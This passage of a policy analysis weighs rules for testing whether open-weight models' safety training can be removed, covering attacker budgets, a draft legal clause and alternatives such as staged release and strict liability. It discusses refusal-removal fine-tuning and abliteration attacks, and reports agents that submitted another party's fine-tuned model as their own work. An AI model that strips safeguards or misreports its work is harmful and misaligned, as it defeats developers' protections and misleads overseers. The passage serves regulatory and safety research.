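If a rule allowed $1,000 for the whole search, a laboratory in mid-October could have paid for all forty runs at the transaction price but not at the advertised price. A developer whose model failed on the fortieth run would have good reason to dispute which price applied.

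A fixed dollar limit gives attackers more computing time as prices fall, but in 2026 prices sometimes rose. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that the trading platform Ornn put the H100 at $3.28 an hour in early September, up 22 percent in a month. At those rates, $1,000 bought about 372 hours in early August and 305 hours a month later. The same model, facing the same attack, could have failed in August and passed in September.

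The formula's time estimate can also be wrong. O'Brien and colleagues report that their attacks took about 17 hours on two H200s, a related chip with more memory, but their wording doesn't make clear whether that was the time for each attack or for all four. Each attack used 8.5 chip-hours if the figure covers all four, which is almost exactly the estimate, but 34 chip-hours, four times the estimate, if it covers only one. At the late-November price of $6.88 an hour for an H200, a 34-chip-hour attack would cost $234, and forty would cost about $9,400. Inefficient software could therefore use up a budget meant to allow a thorough search.

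The attacker's budget should not exceed the cost of training a replacement model. O'Brien and colleagues used about 3.1 × 10²² operations to train each model from scratch. At the speed they measured, that is about 15,600 H100-hours, or $46,000 at the late-November price. A budget for a model of this size should stay far below that.

### Why data and skill cost more

The cost of data depends on what the attacker wants to restore. Data for removing refusals is almost free, because people have published thousands of suitable examples and some attacks need only one prompt. Data for restoring knowledge that the developer filtered out can cost far more. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models with a collection of 24,453 papers, selected by experts, that researchers must apply to use. The collection is part of the same project as the WMDP exams, which with their data cost more than $200,000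 to make, about 290 times the $690 for forty training runs. The biology papers alone would have cost less, since the project covered other subjects too, but the difference is so large that this hardly matters.

Labour can also cost more than computing. If a competent engineer charges $75 an hour, one 40-hour week costs $3,000, more than four times the $690 for computing.

AI agents, which can write code and run experiments, are reducing that cost. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could fine-tune small models without human help. Each agent got a base model, a target exam, internet access and ten hours on one H100 chip, but no starter code or training data. The chip time cost at most about $30 per task.

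In one example, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve the programming ability of a Gemma model with 4 billion weights. It overcame two problems, either of which could have stopped a beginner. The first training run timed out, so the agent cut the number of examples and started again. The trained model then failed to load, so the agent worked out which file was missing and downloaded it. The model's score rose from 0 to 37 percent, and the agent's fees came to $4.62.

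In March 2026 the best agent still averaged only 23.2 percent across seven exams, compared with 51.1 percent for the versions that the models' developers had fine-tuned. Agents did better on some narrow tasks. One raised a Gemma model to 89 percent on a test of using software functions, where Google's own version scored 67 percent. Removing refusals is also a narrow task with a clear measure of success, so the averages probably understate how well agents would do it.

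Progress since then has been fast. By November, Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 33.8 on a revised version of the benchmark. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning an open-weight Qwen model with 35 billion weights on records of stronger agents' successful work, which raised its score from 13.1 to 30.0. The number of tasks in which it completed at least one fine-tuning run rose from 15 of 28 to all 28. In *RSI-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026), similar training raised GLM-5.3's score from 36.6 to 48.2 on six of the exams.

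People can also package fine-tuning skill as written instructions. *AutoTrainess* (2026) turns experienced people's methods for preparing data, training and testing into guidance for agents. Agents with this guidance do better than agents with only a command line. Someone who can't fine-tune a model may soon only need to download an agent to do it for them.

None of these benchmarks tested whether an agent could remove safety training, and a hosted agent might refuse to try. Removing ordinary refusals hardly requires an agent, since free programs already automate it. Agents could make more difference with defended models, where someone has to work out why the usual attack failed.

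### Three meanings of "ordinary"

"Ordinary effort" could mean what typical customers do when they adapt a model. This is the fairest standard for accidental damage, because a developer can find out what its customers do and test for it, and the customers aren't trying to defeat the safeguards. Tsalidis relies on a similar idea in the model liability bill's list of routine changes.

The same list in the bill includes deployment within the limits that the developer's documentation contemplates. That phrase keeps responsibility with the developer in the bill. If a tamper test used it, however, a developer could limit how much fine-tuning the test covers by advising customers to fine-tune very little. A regulator would do better to survey how customers actually fine-tune. Even then, a standard based on typical customers would not cover anyone who deliberately removes a model's safety training.

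Ordinary effort could also mean what a person of general technical skill can do with public tools. This definition is much closer to how people remove safety training from models. It also changes as the tools change, without legislative action.

Its weakness is that it can change after the developer has finished work. A model might withstand everything a competent programmer could do in March and fail in November because someone had released a better agent. If "general skill" includes the ability to give an agent a one-sentence instruction, the skill requirement almost disappears. The choice of agent would also cause disputes. In tests by Rank and colleagues, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7 percent in OpenAI's own agent software but 7.7 percent in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. Two laboratories could run the same AI model in different agent software and reach opposite conclusions about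 what an ordinary person can do with it.

The third meaning of ordinary effort is a fixed list of attacks, such as the nine in TamperBench. A developer can run the attacks before release, and an opposing expert can repeat them in court. No one has to decide how skilled a hypothetical attacker is. A small company may value this certainty more than a lower standard.

But developers will design for the attacks on the list. When Hossain and colleagues tuned two defences against a deliberately weak attack, the defences also did less damage to the models' abilities in five of six cases. A developer would therefore have a commercial reason to design for a weak test, since the resulting model would pass and work better for customers.

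The three meanings suit different parts of a rule. Customer behaviour can define the test for accidental removal, and public tools the test for deliberate removal. The list is most useful as a minimum, so that a laboratory can't pass a model after trying only one weak attack.

### An illustrative clause

The clause below combines them. Every number in it is an illustration.

1. The model shall refuse to help produce biological weapons. A request in Annex A counts as fulfilled if the grader named there scores the answer at 0.5 or more.
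2. The laboratory shall fine-tune copies of the model on harmless jobs that it picks at random from Annex D, with settings that it picks at random from the range given there. At least 90 percent of these copies shall each fulfil no more than 5 percent of the requests.
3. The laboratory shall then try to remove the refusals by any change that the form of release allows the public to make. Across all its attempts, it may spend 350 H100-hours, 80 hours of work by people who can program but do not specialise in attacking models, and $1,000 on data, AI agents and other services. It shall run the attacks in Annex E, and may use any other method, tool or data that the public can obtain without special approval. No copy shall fulfil more than 5 percent of the requests.
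4. A copy counts under paragraphs 2 and 3 only if it keeps at least 90 percent of the released model's score on the exam in Annex B. The released model shall itself give useful answers to at least 95 percent of the harmless requests in that annex.
5. A developer may instead show that no copy made within the limits of paragraphs 2 and 3 scores above 40 percent on the knowledge test in Annex C, which the laboratory shall give without documents or a search tool.
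6. The regulator shall review the limits and annexes every year. It shall publish any change six months before the change takes effect, and the change shall apply only to models released after that date.

Paragraph 2 uses random settings because its purpose is to measure what happens to ordinary customers. TamperBench searches for the most harmful settings even when the training data is harmless. That search shows how badly an unlucky customer could damage a model, but not how often such damage would happen.

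The 350 chip-hours in paragraph 3 cover forty runs of the long attack at the estimated speed, or about ten at the slower one. They would have cost about $1,030 in late November. The 80 hours of labour would cost $6,000 at $75 an hour, roughly three quarters of the total, excluding what the laboratory would pay for grading and the test of harmless jobs.

This limit covers the whole search, which keeps the test affordable for a small developer. If each attempt had its own limit of 350 hours, forty attempts could cost more than $41,000 in computing alone. The disadvantage is that a popular model may attract hundreds of people, each with a similar budget, and only one of them has to succeed. Letting the laboratory start from anything already published partly offsets this, because the laboratory doesn't have to use its budget to repeat other people's discoveries. A regulator could also set a larger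 limit for the most capable models.

Setting the computing limit in chip-hours keeps changes in rental prices from affecting the result, but the rule would need a conversion table for other chips. Shanghai Metals Market's *Launch of the "SMM Computing Power Rental Composite Price Index"* (2026) describes an index that converts several Nvidia and Huawei chips into H100 equivalents. The index is meant for buyers and sellers in China, where hardware is inconsistent and actual prices are opaque, according to Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* (2026). A regulator could use a similar standard unit without the prices. It would have to specify which task it used to compare chips, because a chip that is slow at training may be reasonably good at running a finished model.

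The usefulness condition in paragraph 4 relies on a single exam, which is probably a tolerable simplification. Hossain and colleagues found that when tampering lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score by at least 10 percent, its scores on four tests of other abilities also fell by at least 10 percent in 79 to 89 percent of cases. The condition on the released model is there because some defences make a model less useful before anyone attacks it. Two defences that Hossain and colleagues tested cut the MMLU-Pro scores of Llama models from 38–46 percent to 7–9 percent, and the models still became very harmful after tampering.

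For the yearly review, the regulator could give a public AI agent the computing limit and a short instruction, with no human help, and see whether it could remove the safety training from several models that had recently passed. If it usually succeeded, the 80 hours of labour would no longer be a real obstacle. The regulator should repeat each attempt, because results vary between runs. It should also check that the agent attacked the right model, because a substitute could make a sound model appear to fail. Rank and colleagues found that agents sometimes downloaded a model that somebody else had already fine-tuned and submitted it as their own.

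The six-month delay in paragraph 6 gives developers time to adapt, but paragraph 3 still lets the laboratory use any public method immediately. A developer might therefore fail because of an attack published the week before. That seems harsh, but an attacker would have the same method on the day of release.

### Four models under the clause

No laboratory has run this test, so the results below are predictions from experiments that used other requests and graders.

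| Model | Harmless fine-tuning | Deliberate removal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, an ordinary open model | Probably fails | Fails within minutes |
| The same model with an added defence | Uncertain | Fails |
| The filtered 6.9-billion-weight model | Passes under paragraph 5 | Depends on the data allowed |
| A hosted model with a fine-tuning service | Depends on the provider's checks | Depends on the provider's filters |

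The ordinary model is the easiest case, since Volkov's five-minute attack on Llama 3 8B would use a tiny fraction of the 350 hours.

The effect of harmless fine-tuning is less certain. Hossain and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harmfulness score of 0.35 after it. That could mean 35 percent of the answers scored 1 and the rest 0, or that every answer scored 0.35, in which case none would count as fulfilled under the clause. They had also selected the most harmful settings. But an older Llama model exceeded 5 percent in all three of Qi and colleagues' tests of harmless fine-tuning, so a failure seems more likely than a pass.

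For the hardened model, the developer could choose CRL, a defence that extends circuit breaking. CRL reduced the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 and left the model's MMLU-Pro score about the same. This might help some customers, but it would not change the outcome under paragraph 3, because the model's worst score after a malicious attack was 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model.

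That score gives a minimum share of fulfilled requests. Let *q* be the share of answers that score at least 0.5 and so count as fulfilled. Those answers score at most 1 each and the rest score below 0.5, so the average *m* is less than *q* + 0.5(1 − *q*), which means *q* must be greater than 2*m* − 1. For an average of 0.87, more than 74 percent of the answers would count as fulfilled. For TAR's worst score of 0.76, more than 52 percent would. Both shares are far above the 5 percent limit, and both attacked copies had kept at least 90 percent of their MMLU-Pro scores.

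The filtered model would have to qualify under paragraph 5, because O'Brien and colleagues did not train it to refuse. With the strict filter, it scored 35.4 percent on the version of the biology exam without guessable questions, below the 40 percent limit. Harmless fine-tuning did not restore its knowledge, so it should pass that part. But the unfiltered model scored only 43.0 percent, so a modest change in the limit could remove the filter's advantage.

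The model's result under deliberate attack could depend on the words "without special approval". The laboratory has enough chip-hours to repeat the long attack at least ten times, but researchers must apply for access to the collection of papers that O'Brien and colleagues used. The laboratory would have to assemble a substitute for $1,000, and the model might pass because the substitute was poor. If the collection became freely available the next day, the model's true resistance could fall sharply without any advance in attack methods. A cautious regulator might let the laboratory use restricted collections, on the assumption that they will eventually leak.

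Paragraph 3 refers to changes that the form of release allows because customers can fine-tune the hosted model only if the provider offers that service. If the provider doesn't, there is nothing to test under paragraphs 2 and 3, and any protection would have to come from the separate rules for prompts and settings. If the provider does, the laboratory should buy the service as a customer would. The $1,000 limit then effectively replaces the limit on chip-hours, because customers pay for the training they order.

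The provider could pass by rejecting the harmful examples, refusing to deploy the damaged copy or blocking its answers with a filter, even if the model's own refusals were as easy to remove as Llama's. The pass should lapse if the provider publishes the weights, and the laboratory should then repeat the steps in paragraphs 2 and 3.

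## Objections to the requirement and rules that could replace it

Ordinary open-weight models would fail the illustrative clause, and the hardened ones that researchers have attacked so far would probably fail it too. Critics could therefore call the requirement a de facto ban on open weights, and they would be largely right about the clause as drafted. Legislators could instead test what a model can do once its refusals are gone, slow its release, regulate the people who modify or host it, or make its developer pay for the harm it causes.

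### Whether the requirement amounts to a ban

The clause also lets developers comply through the knowledge test in paragraph 5, but few current models would pass. The test's limit is 40 percent, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from 2024, scored 64.6 percent on a comparable biology exam. In practice, developers could publish only models with little knowledge of biology, either because the models are weak or because the developer filtered the training data.

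Many in the industry oppose restricting open weights. By 3 August 2026, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter dated 24 July. The Axios article *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the release of Kimi K3 prompted the letter, and that the Trump administration had been weighing action against open models. The signatories were therefore arguing against a ban or sanctions, but most of their reasons also apply to a tamper test.

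Some supporters of open weights argue that they let businesses and universities build on advanced models without training their own, create competition, and free customers from dependence on one provider. They concede that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they say defenders need models as capable as attackers' models, and that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and warn that premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas.

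A model fails a tamper test because of what someone could do with a modified copy, not because of demonstrated harm. The evidence so far supports the signatories on this point, since no public source identifies an attack made possible by a model stripped of its safety training. But nobody can recall published weights, so a legislator who waits for such an attack can act only on later models.

Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, objects to laws that assume a single company controls its product after release. A California law required operating systems to collect users' ages, which suits Apple or Microsoft but not a volunteer project with no user accounts. Legislators later exempted systems whose licences let people copy, redistribute and modify them. Slater concludes that duties should depend on what a person or company knows and controls. This is a good argument against making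 developers police every downloaded copy, but a weaker one against a test before release, when the developer still controls the weights and can readily find out how easily someone could remove the safety training.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied to the letter in late July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models, and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He wants all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to go through the same mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models would be exempt. He wrote that whether open models are riskier should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

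Amodei also disputes the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that in biology, a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a defence would take years. The letter's argument about defenders comes mainly from cybersecurity, where a defender can sometimes repair a flaw within hours. Each side may therefore be right about its own field.

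Both sides also have money at stake. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, points out that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, and he says in the headline that the company wants to ban "everything that makes them good". Nvidia, whose chief executive championed the letter, sells the chips that run such models.

Applying the same tests to everyone would still stop some releases. MacCarthy accepts this and writes that mandatory reviews would be ineffective unless dangerous models that failed them were banned. The disagreement is therefore over how many models a rule should stop. A rule that covered only models that are dangerous once their safety training is removed would leave most open models unaffected, whereas the illustrative clause applies to every model.

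Such a rule may also raise a free-speech problem in the United States. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing regime should still include First Amendment protections. A test that a developer must pass before publishing is a form of licensing, so a careful drafter would give the regulator a short deadline and the developer a quick appeal to a court.

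### Research, foreign models and the setting of use

Hardening could also obstruct legitimate work. Thinking Machines points out that researchers discovered how shallow refusals are only because they could study open weights directly. Tse and colleagues add that people fine-tune open models for languages and professions that large developers neglect. A defence that slows all fine-tuning would hinder this work as well as attacks.

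The illustrative clause doesn't prevent this, because paragraph 2 requires only that copies still refuse after harmless fine-tuning. A drafter could also require those copies to learn the tasks they are fine-tuned on, for example by improving at least 90 percent as much as the same model did before the developer hardened it. Vetted researchers could receive the unhardened version.

The partly protected release that Huang and colleagues propose would still allow most customisation. But they exclude attackers who bypass, replace or retrain the protected part, arguing that such people could repurpose another model instead. A legal test could not exclude these attackers. Encrypting part of the model would also prevent researchers from inspecting that part.

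Another objection is that foreign developers would ignore the rule. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argues that a U.S. ban would stop legitimate American users while bad actors abroad downloaded the weights anyway. MacCarthy replies that most people get models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on American cloud services, and that U.S. law can reach both. Compliance could also be a condition of selling in the American market. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also thinks controls can still work once weights are public, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

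This reply is more convincing for large models than for small ones. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists at least 600 gigabytes of chip memory, or eight H200 chips, for the compressed version of Inkling. Renting eight H200s costs about $55 an hour at late-November prices. Many criminals could afford that, but renting usually creates an account and a payment record. A model with 8 billion weights runs on a home computer, so using it creates no rental account or payment record.

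A national rule also can't make dangerous help harder to get than it is from the best foreign model. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. The United States could instead restrict Chinese models, but it had done little of this by mid-October. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had neither imposed a blanket ban nor put the Chinese developers on its trade blacklist over claims that they had copied American models.

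Slater also cites the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that safety is not a property of a model alone, because the harm depends on how and where people use it. The framework by Tse and colleagues supports this. They judge a release by what the model can do, who could misuse it, where it will run and how well society could withstand the harm. Whether a model is acceptable in a country could therefore depend on whether companies there that make DNA to order check every sequence.

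The objection is strongest for harms such as fraud, where banks, telephone companies and the police can all intervene before a model's answer leads to a victim's loss. It is weaker against testing an open model with its safeguards removed, because the developer can't choose where people will run it. A drafter can partly answer the objection by applying the requirement only where the model's help is likely to be the one thing a person lacks to cause harm.

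### Assuming that someone will remove the safeguards

The four replacements avoid different parts of the measurement problem.

| Replacement | Blanks it removes | Blanks that remain | New question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the stripped model's capability | Ordinary effort and pass mark for refusals; most of the need for a usefulness limit | Protected subject, attacker's budget, limit on capability | How much capability is too much, and compared with what? |
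| Staged release | None for good, but it postpones them all | All of them, once the weights are due | What evidence should end a stage? |
| Duties on modifiers and hosts | Attacker's budget and ordinary effort | Protected behaviour and a pass mark | How would a host know that a model is stripped? |
| Strict liability | All of them | None | Did the model cause the harm, and can its developer pay? |

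OpenAI tried the first approach before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the company's researchers simulated an attacker who had technical expertise, strong training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero while preserving its general abilities.

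They then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser, gave it specialist questions from public and internal collections, and had it practice finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles from competitions and blocked websites that published the solutions.

The altered model beat OpenAI's o3, a hosted model, by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four outside tests by SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, with a browser. It did worse than o3 on every cybersecurity test and, like o3, scored zero on five simulated networks unless it received hints. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of dangerous capability, and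 these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

The released model scored zero on one of the biology tests, a set of long questions about biological threats, because it refused to answer them. The altered model, with its refusals removed, scored above the human experts.

The comparison with other open models is biased toward overstating what gpt-oss adds, because OpenAI did not fine-tune those models and they may be more capable than their scores suggest. But the tests may also understate what gpt-oss can do. The researchers acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools fairly simple, so a better attacker might get more out of the model. Most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and none measured what a person could accomplish with the model's help.

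OpenAI was right to assume that people would remove gpt-oss's refusals. Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* reports that hundreds of abliterated versions, which are modified to suppress refusals, have appeared since gpt-oss was released.

Thinking Machines ran a similar test before releasing Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small in July 2026. It fine-tuned copies to comply with harmful requests, tested them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tasks, and found no new uplift over existing open-weight models. But its account gives neither the scores nor the attacker's budget, so an outsider can't tell how hard the company tried.

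Both companies relied partly on a comparison with models that people could already download. This is reasonable for a single release but risky as a legal standard, because every new model raises the baseline for the next one. Suppose a rule let each model score 3 points higher than the best one already public. After ten releases at the limit, the best public model would score 30 points higher without any developer having broken the rule. OpenAI's researchers warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well, which in a statute means setting a fixed ceiling.

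The budget would also need a new figure. At late-November prices, $1 million buys about 340,000 H100-hours, nearly 1,000 times the 350 hours in the illustrative clause. A large company could afford a test that large, but a university could not. A regulator could start with a cheap test of every model's knowledge and require the expensive test only for models that come close to the ceiling.

A capability test would let developers publish models that are harmless even without their safety training, which for now answers much of the objection that the requirement amounts to a ban. But OpenAI's researchers think even small open models may eventually reach the "High" capability level. Developers could then publish such models only by leaving out the dangerous knowledge or finding a way to stop users from restoring it. The rule would then depend on the same unsolved problem as a rule about safety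 training.

### Releasing the weights in stages

A developer can keep a model on its own computers at first and publish the weights later. Thinking Machines describes four kinds of access that could come before publication:

- Defenders use the model early, to find and repair weaknesses.
- Vetted defenders fine-tune it, to build tools that detect or block attacks.
- Vetted safety researchers examine its weights and internal activity.
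- The public uses a monitored version, so that the developer can see how people misuse it.

The company would widen access only when the evidence supports it, so publication is not an automatic last step. It has not yet decided what evidence should be enough or what should stop the process.

Z.ai, the Chinese developer that co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, tried a short delay in August 2026. It held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During those weeks, only selected security partners could use the model, under controlled conditions. In eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI says this is the first time he knows of that a Chinese laboratory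 has publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Concordia is Z.ai's partner on the framework, so his view is not fully independent.

The delay gave defenders a head start, but probably a small one. Z.ai reported that its GLM models had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, and two weeks is little time to repair that many. The company also acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model after publication.

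A waiting period is easy to enforce, because a court only has to compare two dates. A statute could require, say, 90 days of hosted access before a developer publishes the weights of a highly capable model. But unless the statute also specified what would stop publication, developers could publish any model after the wait, however dangerous it was.

Tse and colleagues partly fill this gap by sorting models into three zones. A green model is acceptable even after someone maliciously fine-tunes it, so the developer can publish it. A yellow model gets a restricted or staged release, and a red model stays unpublished. The structure is sensible, but the developer still needs a test to decide which zone a model belongs in. A voluntary scheme also doesn't solve a problem that Özcan and colleagues warned about in 2025, which is that without common standards, one company could freely publish a model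 that another considered too dangerous to release.

### Duties on people who modify or host models

A law could also regulate the person who removes the safety training. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) suggests how to do this without covering everyone who fine-tunes a model. The rule would apply only if the law already regulated the original model and the modifier had knowingly and significantly altered its safeguards, or had another reason to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk. The modifier would then have to register the modified model and show either that it did not raise the risk too far or that they had reduced the risk in some other way.

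This test would cover people whom the European Commission's computing threshold misses, since anyone who strips a model of its safeguards has altered them on purpose. The regulator wouldn't need to measure how much effort the removal took. A business that accidentally weakened a model's refusals would usually have no duties unless it had reason to suspect the damage.

Enforcement against people who modify models would be difficult. More than a thousand accounts have posted models with their refusals removed, and the account owners can use false names or live abroad. Someone who does this to defy AI companies is also unlikely to register with a regulator. Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance and rules for the original developers, and regulate modifiers only if evidence of harm justified it. But they acknowledge that many of the possible duties on original developers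 would be impractical for open models.

Hosts are easier to find, and Tse and colleagues regard the sites that distribute models as the natural place for identity checks and monitoring once the developer has lost control. California has already adopted part of this approach for AI-generated media, with a rule against knowingly offering systems that fail to add the required labels. A similar rule could bar sites from knowingly offering anonymous users copies of dangerous models with their safety training removed.

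The word "knowingly" would cause most of the disputes. Labels such as "uncensored" are only claims, and an uploader could omit them to avoid attention. The law could therefore require large sites to run a refusal test on any modified model that passes a certain number of downloads. This would take much less work than a tamper test because the host would not have to attack the model. Researchers and police with a legitimate use for stripped models could get them after an identity check.

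Such a rule could have a noticeable effect for a while if it removed the few accounts that make most of the compressed copies. It would not eliminate models stripped of their safety training, many of which have already spread to other platforms.

### Strict liability for catastrophic harm

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, would dispense with the test altogether. Under its separate product liability bill, an injured person must prove that a model was defective. Under this one, the developer of a frontier model would owe damages for catastrophic harm even if it had taken every precaution. The harm would have to reach one of four thresholds:

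- at least 100 deaths
- serious injury or illness for at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months

Section 5(d) makes a developer that releases open weights strictly liable for "all reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm" from any use of the model, or of any model derived from it, within five years of release. Suppose a developer publishes a model in January 2027, a stranger removes its refusals in March, and someone uses the altered copy in an attack that kills 150 people in 2030. The developer would almost certainly be liable, since anyone who publishes weights can foresee that people will do this to them.

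The effect of the five-year limit is less certain. Section 5(b) makes developers liable for all catastrophic harm that a frontier model causes, with no time limit and no requirement that the harm be foreseeable. If the attack happened in 2033, the victims would rely on that section, and the developer would argue that the specific provision for open weights overrides the general one. A legislature that adopted the bill should state in the text which provision controls.

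The person who removed a model's safety training would usually owe nothing under the bill. Section 6 exempts hosts, universities, users and most businesses that build on a model, unless they are affiliated with its developer, though other laws could still apply to them. Holding the original developer liable gives victims a defendant they can find, but it also makes the developer pay for a stranger's deliberate act. The bill's supporters justify this by comparing AI development to other unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting.

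No one would have to set an attacker's budget or a pass mark, but a court would still have to decide whether the model caused the harm. Victims might struggle to prove it, because the developer has no record of how a downloaded model is used, and the attacker may also have used textbooks or several other models. The bill would also not cover harms below its thresholds, such as a poisoning that killed 20 people, even if a model stripped of its safety training had supplied every step.

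The suggested definition of a frontier developer requires a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, or roughly $200 million of computing at late-November prices. The bill wouldn't cover developers below that threshold, however dangerous their models were. A company above it might still be unable to pay for a catastrophe, and the bill doesn't require insurance. The bill covers foreign developers whose models people use in the state, but collecting the money from a company in China would be harder.

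The ban objection also applies to strict liability, perhaps with more force. A developer that passes a tamper test can publish its model with some confidence, but under strict liability it could pass every available test and still owe ruinous damages years later for what a stranger did with a copy. That risk might stop cautious companies from ever publishing weights without deterring companies that have few assets to lose.
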